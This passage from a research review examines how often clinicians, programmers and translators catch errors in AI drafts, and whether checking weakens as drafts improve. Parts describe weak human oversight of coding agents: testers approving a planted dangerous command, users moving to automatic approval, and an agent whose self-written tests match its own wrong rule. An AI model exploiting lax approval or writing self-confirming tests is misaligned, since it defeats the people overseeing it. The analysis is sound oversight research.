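The estimate works sentence by sentence. A language model trained for the purpose takes each sentence of the clinician's reply and looks for content in the draft that the clinician would not have to rewrite. If it finds some, that counts as a match (M). If not, the clinician would have to add the sentence (A). Whatever is left of the draft at the end counts as sentences to delete (D). On a test set of 50 examples, the model's decisions on whether there was a match agreed with those of human annotators 96% of the time. The three counts give a score that the paper calls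 edit-F1:

edit-F1 = 2M / (2M + A + D)

Suppose a clinician's reply has seven sentences and the draft has 15, three of which match sentences in the reply. The clinician would have to delete 12 sentences and add four, so the score is 6/22, or 27%. These proportions are close to the averages for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model in the study. About 20% of the content in its drafts matched the clinician's reply, and the drafts covered about 43% of what the clinician wrote.

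The paper treats such a score as the expected reduction in editing, provided that adding and deleting a sentence take equal effort. But the baseline in the example is 22 steps because it includes deleting all 15 sentences of the draft and then writing all seven of the reply. Editing the draft takes 16 steps, while a clinician who starts with an empty box has only seven sentences to write.

Compared with the empty box, the draft saves the clinician from writing three sentences but adds 12 to read and delete. It saves time only if dealing with an unwanted sentence takes less than a quarter as long as writing a new one. That seems plausible if the clinician deletes whole paragraphs at once, but less plausible if they check every sentence first. We therefore can't tell from the score of 26% whether the drafts save time or waste it.

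| Source of the draft | Messages | Edit-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted with the kinds of content clinicians include | 100 partly synthetic messages | 26% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, plain prompt | The same 100 | 25% |
| GPT-OSS, plain prompt | The same 100 | 5% |
| Another clinician | 40 of the same messages | 24% |
| Small models run locally, average for each method | 300 real messages, compared with the replies actually sent | 9% to 15% |

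For the fourth row, Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, and it scored no better than the best AI drafts. A low score may therefore mean either that a draft is bad or that two competent people would answer differently. The last row is lower partly because the real replies contained stock paragraphs and drew on information that the models never had. To protect patients' privacy, the researchers did not run the commercial models on real messages, so their scores on those messages are unknown.

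The claim about lost time comes from Dartmouth's press release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*. It says only that physicians "may" spend longer editing than writing, and that future work will study how much time editing takes. In the release, Timothy Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the paper, says colleagues report saving about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that a draft offers a substantial benefit only if the doctor has to edit less than 30% of it. The 25% to 26% result is about how closely drafts match clinicians' replies, and the drafts' effect on working time has not been measured.

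The estimate also assumes that clinicians would edit each draft until it matched the reply they would have written themselves. The Boston oncologists edited much less than that. Their usual reply was 34 words long and GPT-4's drafts were 169, but the average edited reply was only nine words shorter than the draft. Real editing is therefore probably lighter than the Dartmouth scores suggest. Lighter editing means less work for doctors, but it may not be good for patients, because some of what a doctor leaves in or forgets to add may matter.

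In the Dartmouth data, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but small local models given a plain prompt did so in only 2% of their drafts. The same models offered a medical assessment in 89% of their drafts, against 34% of the clinicians' replies. In an example from the press release, a 32-year-old woman who took an acid reflux drug wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI reply suggested that the medicine might call for a change of diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A doctor editing that draft would have found no false sentence to correct and would have had to notice that the question was missing.

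Clinicians prefer drafts written by newer models. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 patient messages without knowing which system had written them. Drafts from Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality, while those from the hospital's own systems, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected the hospital's drafts to need less editing, with average effort ratings of 1.46 and 1.41 on a four-point scale, against 2.38 for Epic's. But these ratings could only account for errors the clinicians noticed, so a draft that overlooked a blood clot could still be rated as needing little editing if the clinician overlooked it too.

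## What do programmers catch and repair in AI-written code?

Programmers throw away much of the code that AI writes. In a public collection of almost 18,000 logged sessions with AI agents, 59% of the agents' code ended up in the developers' saved work, and people deleted most of the rest. But nobody appears to have measured what share of errors programmers catch in AI-written code.

A programmer can correct AI code when deciding whether to accept a suggestion, when reworking the code before submitting it, or when reviewing a finished change. There are good records of how much code people discard or change at each stage, but few of why.

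### What compilers and tests can catch

Code differs from prose because software can find some of its errors before a person reads it. A compiler, which turns code into a form the computer can run, rejects invalid syntax and, in many languages, code that uses text where a number is required. Automated tests check whether the code gives the expected results on chosen inputs. An AI agent can use both to find and fix its own mistakes before the programmer sees them.

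Compilers and tests don't help much when working code implements the wrong requirement. Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days, and an agent writes code that refuses them after 14. The code compiles. A test that submits a return on day 20 would fail, but only if the test's author knew the policy. If the agent also wrote the tests, they may expect 14 days too, and the code would pass.

Tests also miss many security flaws because they usually check what ordinary users do. A page that shows customers their orders may work for every customer and still show a stranger's order to anyone who changes the order number in the web address. In BaxBench, a benchmark in which models write the server side of web applications, roughly half of the programs that worked correctly were still exploitable, according to *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026). That share depends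 on the models tested.

Programmers have an advantage over translators and doctors in catching obvious errors, because the computer finds those for them. The errors they must find themselves are more like the fluent mistranslations that Yamada's students missed.

### Accepting a suggestion

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The trial randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. In the code editor Cursor, the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, a widely cited figure. After rejecting a suggestion, they either tried another prompt or gave up. One developer wasted at least an hour on a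 task this way before doing it without AI.

Many accepted suggestions don't last long. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) followed 5,831 suggestions that 1,141 developers had accepted. An extension to the developers' code editor saved the file whenever they paused for a second. Developers abandoned 31% of the suggestions within 15 minutes, and 21% of first edits removed the suggestion. Most suggestions ended up either deleted or nearly intact. In 36% of cases, the developer's own additions made up less than 5% of the final code.

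This all-or-nothing pattern makes sense for short pieces of code, because a programmer loses little by discarding a few lines that took a second to generate. But the deletion doesn't show what was wrong with the code, and the same is true of a discarded reply to a customer.

Liang and colleagues also used a language model to classify the edits. It labeled 56% of the saved versions as changing what the code did, 14% as improving its quality, 10% as adjusting details such as names and values, and 9% as removing the suggestion. The 56% includes new functions that developers added to code that may have been fine, so it isn't an error rate.

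At Google, developers' most common action after accepting an AI edit was deleting something (32.9%), followed by typing (28.7%), according to *Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice* (2025). Some of this was probably ordinary work elsewhere in the file, but some developers may have been deleting the edit they had just accepted. An acceptance rate like GitHub's doesn't show such deletions.

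### Reworking code before submitting it

The sessions mentioned at the start of this section come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected them from more than 700 public repositories, where projects store their code and its history. The developers had installed a tool that records each session with an agent, links it to the resulting commit (a saved set of changes), and records whether the agent or the person wrote each line.

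Of the code the agents produced, 59.4% reached a commit. Developers deleted 29.8%, and either they or the agent overwrote the rest. Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote more than 99% of the committed code (known as vibe coding), compared with 55.9% in sessions where both wrote code. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher figure could mean either that the agent's code was better or that developers checked it less.

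Developers also corrected the agents by talking to them. In sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, they corrected or rejected the agent's work, or reported a failure, after about 46% of turns. In a further 4.5%, they interrupted the agent while it was working.

These figures come from early adopters who agreed to make their sessions public. Not every deletion is a caught error, since a developer might ask for a feature, look at it and decide against it. Unlike a keystroke log, the session log includes the conversation, which may explain the deletion.

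In a survey of developers in METR's trial, 75% said they read every line of AI-generated code, 56% said they often had to make major changes to clean it up, and all of them reported modifying it. Researchers also labelled screen recordings of 44 tasks on which AI was allowed, and found that developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, although the developers believed it had saved them 20% of their time. These results describe the tools of early 2025. From August 2025 METR ran a second experiment with 57 developers, and METR (2026) published the results in February:

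| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second experiment, 10 developers from the original trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second experiment, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the newer estimates unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore probably missed the tasks AI helped with most, and METR thinks the true speedup was larger. The update has no new figures for acceptance or cleanup, so the 44% and the 9% shouldn't be used to describe current tools.

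Developers may not notice how much their editing habits change when they use AI. Half of the participants in *Evolving with AI* (2026) said AI had not affected how often they edited their code. But in the logs, AI users' average number of deletions rose by about 102 a month, compared with 7.6 for non-users. AI users also typed more over time, so some of the extra deletions may come from writing more code.

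### Review in public projects

Projects accepted 83.8% of AI agents' pull requests and 91.0% of people's, according to *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025). They merged most pull requests from both groups without revision. Those that needed revision took a median of two further commits in both groups.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, give a rare count of how often people rewrite agents' code by hand. They inspected the history of 325 merged pull requests that a public dataset attributed to agents. The agent made all the substantive code changes in 67.1% of them, a person made all of them in 6.2%, and both made some in 21.8%. The other 4.9% were unclear. A person therefore wrote some or all of the substantive code in 28% of the pull requests, although some of that code may have been additions rather than corrections.

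In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular GitHub projects and found that 61.4% had no recorded review. AI alone reviewed many of the others. By their counts, at least one person reviewed just 16% of the pull requests.

However, the comparison changes when it is limited to projects that received pull requests from both agents and people:

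| Recorded review | Agents' pull requests (9,616) | People's pull requests (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| By people only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| By both | 24.4% | 14.3% |

In these projects, people reviewed 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of those written by other people. Much of the 61.4% therefore reflects which projects the agents worked in, rather than reviewers ignoring agents' code. A developer working alone with an agent may also read the code carefully and merge it without leaving a comment.

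In the same projects, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 2% of human comments on people's pull requests. Most of the other comments fell into a broad category that ranged from detailed criticism to "thanks", so the number of comments is a poor measure of how carefully anyone read the code.

Haider and Zimmermann sorted 19,450 reviewer comments on specific lines of agents' pull requests into 12 themes, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises the research and lists documentation, code structure, style, testing and security among reviewers' concerns. A separate analysis of 278,790 review conversations found that AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human code. The extra rounds could mean that the AI-generated code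 had more faults or that reviewers trusted it less.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at a medium-sized software firm as AI took over most of the code writing. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The firm paid for AI coding tools without usage limits. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

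Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Total pull requests more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
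|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled, so the same amount of written criticism was spread over far more code. The total number of pull requests tripled and the share without human review rose from 11% to 32%, so roughly nine times as many had no human review.

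Approval without comment doesn't prove that the reviewer skipped the code, since good code may need no comment. Pull requests labelled as AI-authored drew about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size. They also took about 20% longer from first human review to merge, but did not go through more rounds of revision. He et al. think reviewers engaged more with these changes without requiring more rework.

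### What a flat revert rate can show

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier pull request, fell slightly. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If weaker review had let through many more AI-written changes with serious, obvious faults, developers should have had to undo more changes.

But a flat revert rate can't tell us how many errors reviewers caught. It depends on how many changes are faulty, how many of the faults reviewers catch, and how many of the remaining ones lead to a revert. Here are three invented cases with the same result:

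| | Faulty changes | Caught in review | Faulty changes merged | Share of these later reverted | Revert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 60% | 4% | 50% | 2% |
| Better code, weaker review | 5% | 20% | 4% | 50% | 2% |
| Same code, weaker review, fewer faults noticed | 10% | 20% | 8% | 25% | 2% |

For simplicity, the percentages of faulty and reverted changes are shares of all changes submitted. In the second case, customers are no worse off, even though reviewers catch a much smaller share of the faults. In the third, twice as many faults reach customers. A manager who saw only the last column could not tell these cases apart.

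Developers also tend to revert changes that cause obvious failures soon after release, such as one that crashes the checkout page within an hour. If a change makes the shop wrongly refuse returns after 14 days, the error may go unnoticed, and a developer who does notice it will probably correct the number in a new pull request, which doesn't count as a revert.

Rapid growth in merged changes can also lower the revert rate. Suppose developers merge 1,000 changes in January and undo 20 of them in April, when they merge 2,000 new ones. Reverts then make up about 1% of April's changes, although 2% of January's were bad. The effect is smaller when developers revert bad changes quickly, but He and colleagues list this dilution among the weaknesses of their measure.

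He and colleagues also looked at bug fixes. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, a developer was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature. But at the level of AI use reached by April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. The researchers had no data from the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether developers were clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones written by AI.

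### How long merged code lasts

Some errors become visible only when a later change replaces the faulty lines. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues tracked 648,959 lines of merged code in 215 public repositories until the end of 2025, at least five months after each merge. They separated Devin, an agent sold as an autonomous software engineer, from assistants that work more closely with a developer, mainly GitHub's Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. The figures below give each pull request equal weight because a few very large ones would otherwise dominate the results.

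| Author of the code | Lines modified within 14 days | Lines modified by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised assistants | 8.3% | 24.1% |
| Devin | 12.0% | 38.0% |
| People | 9.6% | 34.5% |

Within the same project, code from supervised assistants lasted longer than human code, while Devin's code lasted about as long as human code. The reasons for later changes were similar. About 36% of commits that modified agents' code were bug fixes, compared with 33% for human code.

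Other researchers have reached different conclusions. Popescu and colleagues found that human code lasted longer than code from every agent they studied. Xia and Miller found that human and agent code lasted about equally long, but that agent code needed more bug fixes. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) analysed their own data in 88 ways to find out how much of the disagreement came from method. For example, they varied how they tracked lines that moved and whether they compared code across projects or within them. For supervised assistants, these choices changed the size of the difference in survival but almost never its direction. Some methods made Devin's code look shorter-lived than human code, but no comparison within projects detected a difference.

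Researchers also found that people made most of the later changes to agents' code, so human correction continues long after the merge. But code surviving unchanged is weak evidence that it is correct. A programmer may leave a line alone because it works, because nobody understands it well enough to change it, or because nobody has found what is wrong with it.

### Do programmers notice security flaws?

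In the main controlled experiment on security, from 2023, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues compared programmers working with and without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and often rated insecure solutions as secure, according to *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025). Most of Biro's doctors were similarly confident that their drafts were safe. There appears to be no newer controlled experiment that tests whether programmers notice security flaws in AI-written code.

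This result doesn't show what share of the AI's flaws programmers catch, because the participants may have written some of the flaws in the finished programs themselves. The assistants of 2023 were also much weaker than today's. Researchers could measure this share by planting flaws in code from a current model and asking programmers to review it.

In a more recent study of real projects, Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns, on the files in each commit before and after the change. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 potential vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when the developer and the agent both wrote code and 0.12 when the developer wrote all of it.

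People who write some of the code themselves may notice more of the agent's flaws. But developers may also choose vibe coding for different kinds of software, such as new web applications with more places for an attacker to get in. Semgrep also checks only committed code, so the count leaves out flaws that developers spotted and deleted beforehand. It would probably miss the order page that shows customers each other's purchases, because the fault there is a missing check rather than a suspicious line of code.

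## Do people check less carefully as drafts get better?

People probably miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, but the clearest evidence comes from radiologists reading scans, not from editors correcting text. A better draft can still lead to a better final text because it gives the editor fewer errors to miss, unless the remaining errors are more serious or the editor has many more drafts to check.

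### How far can the catch rate fall?

The number of errors left after editing depends on both the draft and the editor:

remaining errors = errors in the draft × (1 − catch rate)

In Yamada's experiments, students caught 77.7% of the 31 major errors in the older system's draft, leaving about 6.9, and 68% of the 10 in the newer system's draft, leaving about 3.2. The newer system would have led to a worse text, with more than 6.9 major errors left, only if students had caught fewer than 31% of the errors in its draft.

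By the same arithmetic, a draft with fewer than 6.9 major errors would have been better than the older edited text even without any review. Improving the model can therefore do more good than editing when editors catch few errors. The doctors in Biro's experiment caught only about a third of the faulty drafts. A model that produced half as many faulty drafts would have helped patients more than the doctors' review did, provided the faults were no more serious.

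If people check better drafts less carefully, more serious errors may get through even as the total number of errors falls. Suppose 100 draft replies to customers contain 18 clumsy phrases and two false refund dates, which cost customers money, and support workers catch 80% of each kind of error. A new model removes 16 of the clumsy phrases but still gets both dates wrong. The workers then check less carefully and catch only 50% of each kind. The total number of remaining errors drops from 4 to 2, but the average number of false dates that reach customers rises from 0.4 to 1.

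Growing volume can also cancel the gain. If an agency's editors did as well as Yamada's students, but the agency used the time saved to publish three times as many texts, it would publish 9.6 major errors for every 6.9 it published before. Each text would still have fewer major errors on average. The total matters more in software, because an attacker needs only one flaw, and merged code roughly tripled at the company He and colleagues studied.

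This arithmetic doesn't show whether people check less carefully. The catch rate may fall only because the easy errors are gone, as in Yamada's text. To measure how carefully people check, researchers have to give them the same errors under different conditions.

### Why editors might miss more

#### Rare errors

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 test cases to a hospital's normal breast cancer screening. Half of the cases showed cancer, but the researchers spread them over nine months so that cancers stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a separate session, where cancers were common. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a news report on the study, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal screening and 12% in the separate session.

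The scans were identical, so harder cases can't explain the gap. People may concentrate more in a test than on an ordinary working day, which could explain part of it.

If checking drafts worked like checking these scans, editors would miss a larger share of faults when faults were rare, but that alone would not cancel the benefit of a better model. If half of 1,000 drafts were faulty and editors missed 12% of the faulty ones, 60 would get through. If 1% were faulty and editors missed 30% of those, three would get through.

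The effect may be much stronger for errors that hardly ever occur. In the phone game Airport Scanner, players search X-ray images of luggage for banned items. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an analysis of about 200 million of these searches. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. At those rates, in a million bags, players would miss an item that appears in 1% of bags 800 times and one that appears in 0.15% about 1,100 times. The comparison is rough, because each detection rate is an average over items of different frequency, but it suggests that the number of missed errors can rise even as errors become rarer.

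Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, points out that a particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer than cancer itself. Particular kinds of error in drafts may likewise be much rarer than errors overall. A doctor who adjusts the tone of every second reply may see a draft that overlooks a blood clot only once in a career.

These tasks all involve searching images, which is different from reading a text. Some of the misses in the laboratory were also hasty responses, which people corrected when they were able to change their last answer. An editor can usually reread a draft before sending it, though an editor with a long queue may not.

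#### Trust

An editor who has approved 200 good drafts has a reason to read the next one less closely. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on both problems. They distinguish automation bias from complacency, in which people monitor a system too little when other tasks compete for their attention. Both affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. A hospital whose doctors edit AI drafts therefore can't assume that senior doctors are immune, or that a reminder to read carefully will solve the problem.

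The review predates language models by a decade, and most of the systems it covers gave alarms or recommendations rather than drafts. Trusting the drafts is also partly sensible. If 199 of 200 drafts are fine, reading each one as if it were probably wrong wastes a lot of time. But a good record on routine messages may lead someone to trust drafts of unusual ones, where the model is less reliable.

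#### Anchoring

Editors may also anchor on the wording of the draft. Yamada reports that students changed machine drafts slightly less than students in an earlier study had changed their own first drafts (0.210 against 0.229 on the same scale). This is weak evidence of anchoring, since the machine drafts may have needed fewer changes. The Boston oncologists are a better example, because their edited replies stayed close to GPT-4's drafts in length and content.

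Anchoring can happen even with a poor draft, so it can explain why editors miss errors, but it doesn't by itself explain why they would miss more over time. Better drafts may strengthen anchoring, though, because fluent wording gives editors fewer reasons to start again.

#### Time pressure

Better drafts often lead managers to expect more output. Each reviewer's workload doubled at the company He and colleagues studied, so reviewers may have trusted AI-written code no more than before but had less time for each change. According to research cited in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), anchoring also increases when people have little time to decide, and complacency increases when they have other work to do.

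#### Loss of skill

The original argument about skill comes from industrial control rooms and cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, including monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. But skills decay without use, so an experienced operator who has only monitored a plant for years may handle it like a beginner, and will have to take over when something has gone wrong and the work is harder than usual.

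People also learn how a process behaves only by working with it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have. Many of today's post-editors likewise learned to translate, diagnose or program before AI drafts existed, so studies of them may overstate how well their successors will catch errors.

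Bainbridge also argued that monitoring is close to impossible when little goes wrong. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Managers tried to keep operators alert by making them write a log, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

Editing is more active than watching a dial, because each draft is new and many need some change. As drafts improve, editing becomes more like the monitoring Bainbridge described. A translator has to keep thinking about the translation when correcting every second sentence, but the job becomes mostly watching when only one sentence a day gets corrected.

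### Experiments that vary the quality of the AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports the experiment that people most often cite for the claim that better AI makes people careless. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and choose whom to interview for a software engineering job, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so Dell'Acqua could check every decision against a score. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and the recruiters knew which they had.

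Recruiters with the higher-quality AI judged applications less accurately than those with the lower-quality AI, spent less time on each one, and were more likely to follow the recommendation automatically. Recruiters with the lower-quality AI improved as they learned to work with it. These results came mainly from more experienced recruiters. They could improve on the lower-quality AI's advice, but their independent judgment hurt them when the AI was perfect, because any disagreement with it was a mistake.

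Dell'Acqua explains the result with a model in which slacking is a rational choice. A candidate is either good or bad, and the AI's recommendation gives the recruiter a probability P that the candidate is good. The recruiter can then follow the AI for nothing, or study the application at a cost C and find the right answer for certain. If a correct decision is worth 1, checking pays only when

C < P < 1 − C.

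A more precise AI moves P closer to 0 or 1, so the recruiter checks fewer applications. The table shows an example in which half of the candidates are good and checking costs a fifth of what a correct decision is worth.

| AI's own error rate | Applications decided without checking | AI's errors caught | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (pure guessing) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 35% | 10% | 96% | 1.4% |
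| 25% | 40% | 84% | 4.0% |
| 12.5% | 74% | 70% | 3.7% |
| 3.1% | 94% | 61% | 1.2% |

The catch rate falls all the way down the table, but the final decisions get worse only at first, then improve once the AI is accurate enough to make up for the missing checks. Dell'Acqua proves that this dip in accuracy occurs, and notes that if checking sometimes fails, as it does in real life, the best AI is more accurate than people working with a useless one. The model therefore supports the claim that a better AI can lead to worse decisions, but not that it always will.

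Retellings of the experiment can overstate its findings. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which says that recruiters with high-quality AI became "lazy, careless, and less skilled in their own judgment". But the experiment measured effort and accuracy while people had the AI's advice. To show that they had lost skill, Dell'Acqua would have had to test them again without the AI. The recruiters were also choosing between candidates, not correcting a text, and had been told how good their AI was, which most editors have to work out from the drafts.

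Beck and colleagues tested whether people form such an impression from the first few suggestions, and found no sign of it. They asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. For each figure, the workers saw a table from a report and judged whether the suggested value was correct. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and modelled the wrong ones on errors that language models had made on the same task.

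Each worker saw ten tables. For a random half of the workers, the first three suggestions were all correct, and for the others they were all wrong. The remaining seven suggestions were the same for everyone. Both groups caught about the same number of errors in those seven.

This is good evidence against a strong effect of first impressions, but not against a slow decline in how carefully people check. Four of the last seven suggestions were wrong, so even a worker whose first three were correct soon had reason to be suspicious. Nobody in the experiment saw hundreds of good drafts in a row, as an editor might. An earlier experiment that Beck and colleagues cite did find that order mattered: people relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

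Some workers in the experiment only had to mark wrong values as incorrect, while others also had to enter the right ones. The second group let more errors through but rejected fewer correct values, and their overall accuracy was about the same (68% against 66%). Post-editors are always in the second group's position, because they can't correct a sentence without writing a better one. A small bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference.

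Workers' attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,200 of them had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, and the more sceptical ones caught more errors but also rejected more correct values. This fits the idea that trust reduces checking, but attitudes were not randomly assigned, so sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways.

The catch rate also depended heavily on the kind of error:

| Error in the suggested value | Share of workers who caught it |
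|---|---|
| Misspelled or invented number | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Number that broke the task's definitions | 31% |

Workers could catch the first two kinds by comparing the value with the table. To catch the third, they had to understand what the number was supposed to measure, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. If a better model stopped copying numbers wrongly but still misunderstood the definitions, the average catch rate would fall towards 31% even if everyone checked as carefully as before.

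### Approvals and interruptions in a coding agent

Anthropic has published data on how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience with it. For most of the period covered, the agent by default asked users to approve each action before taking it. Users could also let it act without asking and interrupt it if needed.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, compares users by how many sessions they had completed:

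| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent ran with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of method rather than a loss of care. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If experienced users had stopped paying attention, interruptions should have become rarer.

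The same figures also support a less reassuring reading. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study, emphasises that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Interruptions rose by only four per hundred turns, while the share of sessions without manual approval doubled. Experienced users still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and it is unclear how many of those they watched.

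Many interruptions also had little to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step alone. The published reasons aren't broken down by experience, so we can't tell whether experienced users interrupted more often to correct mistakes.

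Anthropic lists other possible explanations. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input. The default settings lead beginners to approve each step, so part of the change may reflect people discovering another setting. There is also a selection effect, because people who complete 750 sessions chose to keep using the agent and may have supervised it differently from the start.

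In the report's one comparison over time, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. We would expect this if a better agent needed less correction, but also if it made far fewer mistakes and people corrected a smaller share of them. To tell which happened, Anthropic would need to know how many mistakes the agent made.

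A later experiment did measure how often people catch a dangerous action when approving an agent's requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved the agent's actions as they went. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

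This is the most direct evidence that people check less as harmless requests accumulate. Habit or fatigue could explain it, but the people who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers also had none of their own code at risk. Anthropic published the result when it was replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had a commercial interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Still, the commands were obviously dangerous, so they should have been easier to catch than a subtle bug.

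In ordinary use, people approved 97% of such requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. Neither figure measures how often people catch problems, because most of the requests were probably harmless and a developer may reject a safe plan in favor of a better approach. Still, the difference suggests that the same people can review plans carefully while paying little attention to individual requests. This may be because a plan comes once and affects all the work that follows, while a developer may see dozens of requests to run commands in a day.

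The experiment strengthens one part of Anthropic's argument from February. If people catch so few dangerous commands when they approve each step, experienced users lose little by giving up that check. But the experiment doesn't show that watching and interrupting works better, and nobody has published the share of dangerous actions that experienced users catch that way.

### Has anyone followed the same editors over months?

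No published study seems to have measured the same editors' catch rates repeatedly over months while their drafts improved. The closest studies each lack part of what is needed:

- Evans and colleagues spread their test cases over nine months, but compared the clinic with a single later session instead of looking for a decline along the way.
- Ni and colleagues followed support workers for only four weeks, and did not count the errors in the suggestions they sent.
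- He and colleagues followed a company's developers for more than two years without knowing how many faults the reviewers had missed.
- Yamada counted the errors, but gave the two drafts to different students.

A translation company or hospital could fill this gap by inserting comparable errors into its drafts at a low, steady rate and recording how many each editor catches before and after the model improves. The errors would have to be rare, because frequent ones would make editors more alert than usual. At a rate of 0.5%, an editor who handles 5,000 drafts a year would see only 25 inserted errors. That is too few to show a moderate decline in one editor's checking, but the combined results of 100 editors would be enough to show it. Someone would also have to remove every missed error before the draft reached a customer or patient.

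## Which aids help editors catch more?

In the most comprehensive experiment on professional translators, highlighting suspect words raised the share of inserted critical errors they corrected from 44% to 60–63%. The highlights did not reliably save time or improve the rest of the text. Software that reviews or corrects a text can catch errors that people overlook, but people may then check unmarked passages less carefully.

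### Highlighting suspect words

Quality estimation software predicts which parts of a translation are wrong without comparing it to a correct version. To find out whether these predictions help editors, Sarti and colleagues divided 42 translators into three groups. Six edited the texts first, 24 did the main task, and 12 marked the errors in a sample of the results. Half of each group worked from English into Italian and half into Dutch. An open translation model produced the drafts from medical abstracts and social media posts. The researchers inserted the same 13 errors in both languages.

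Each editor in the main task worked under one of four conditions:

- no highlights
- consensus highlights, on words that at least two of the three earlier editors had changed
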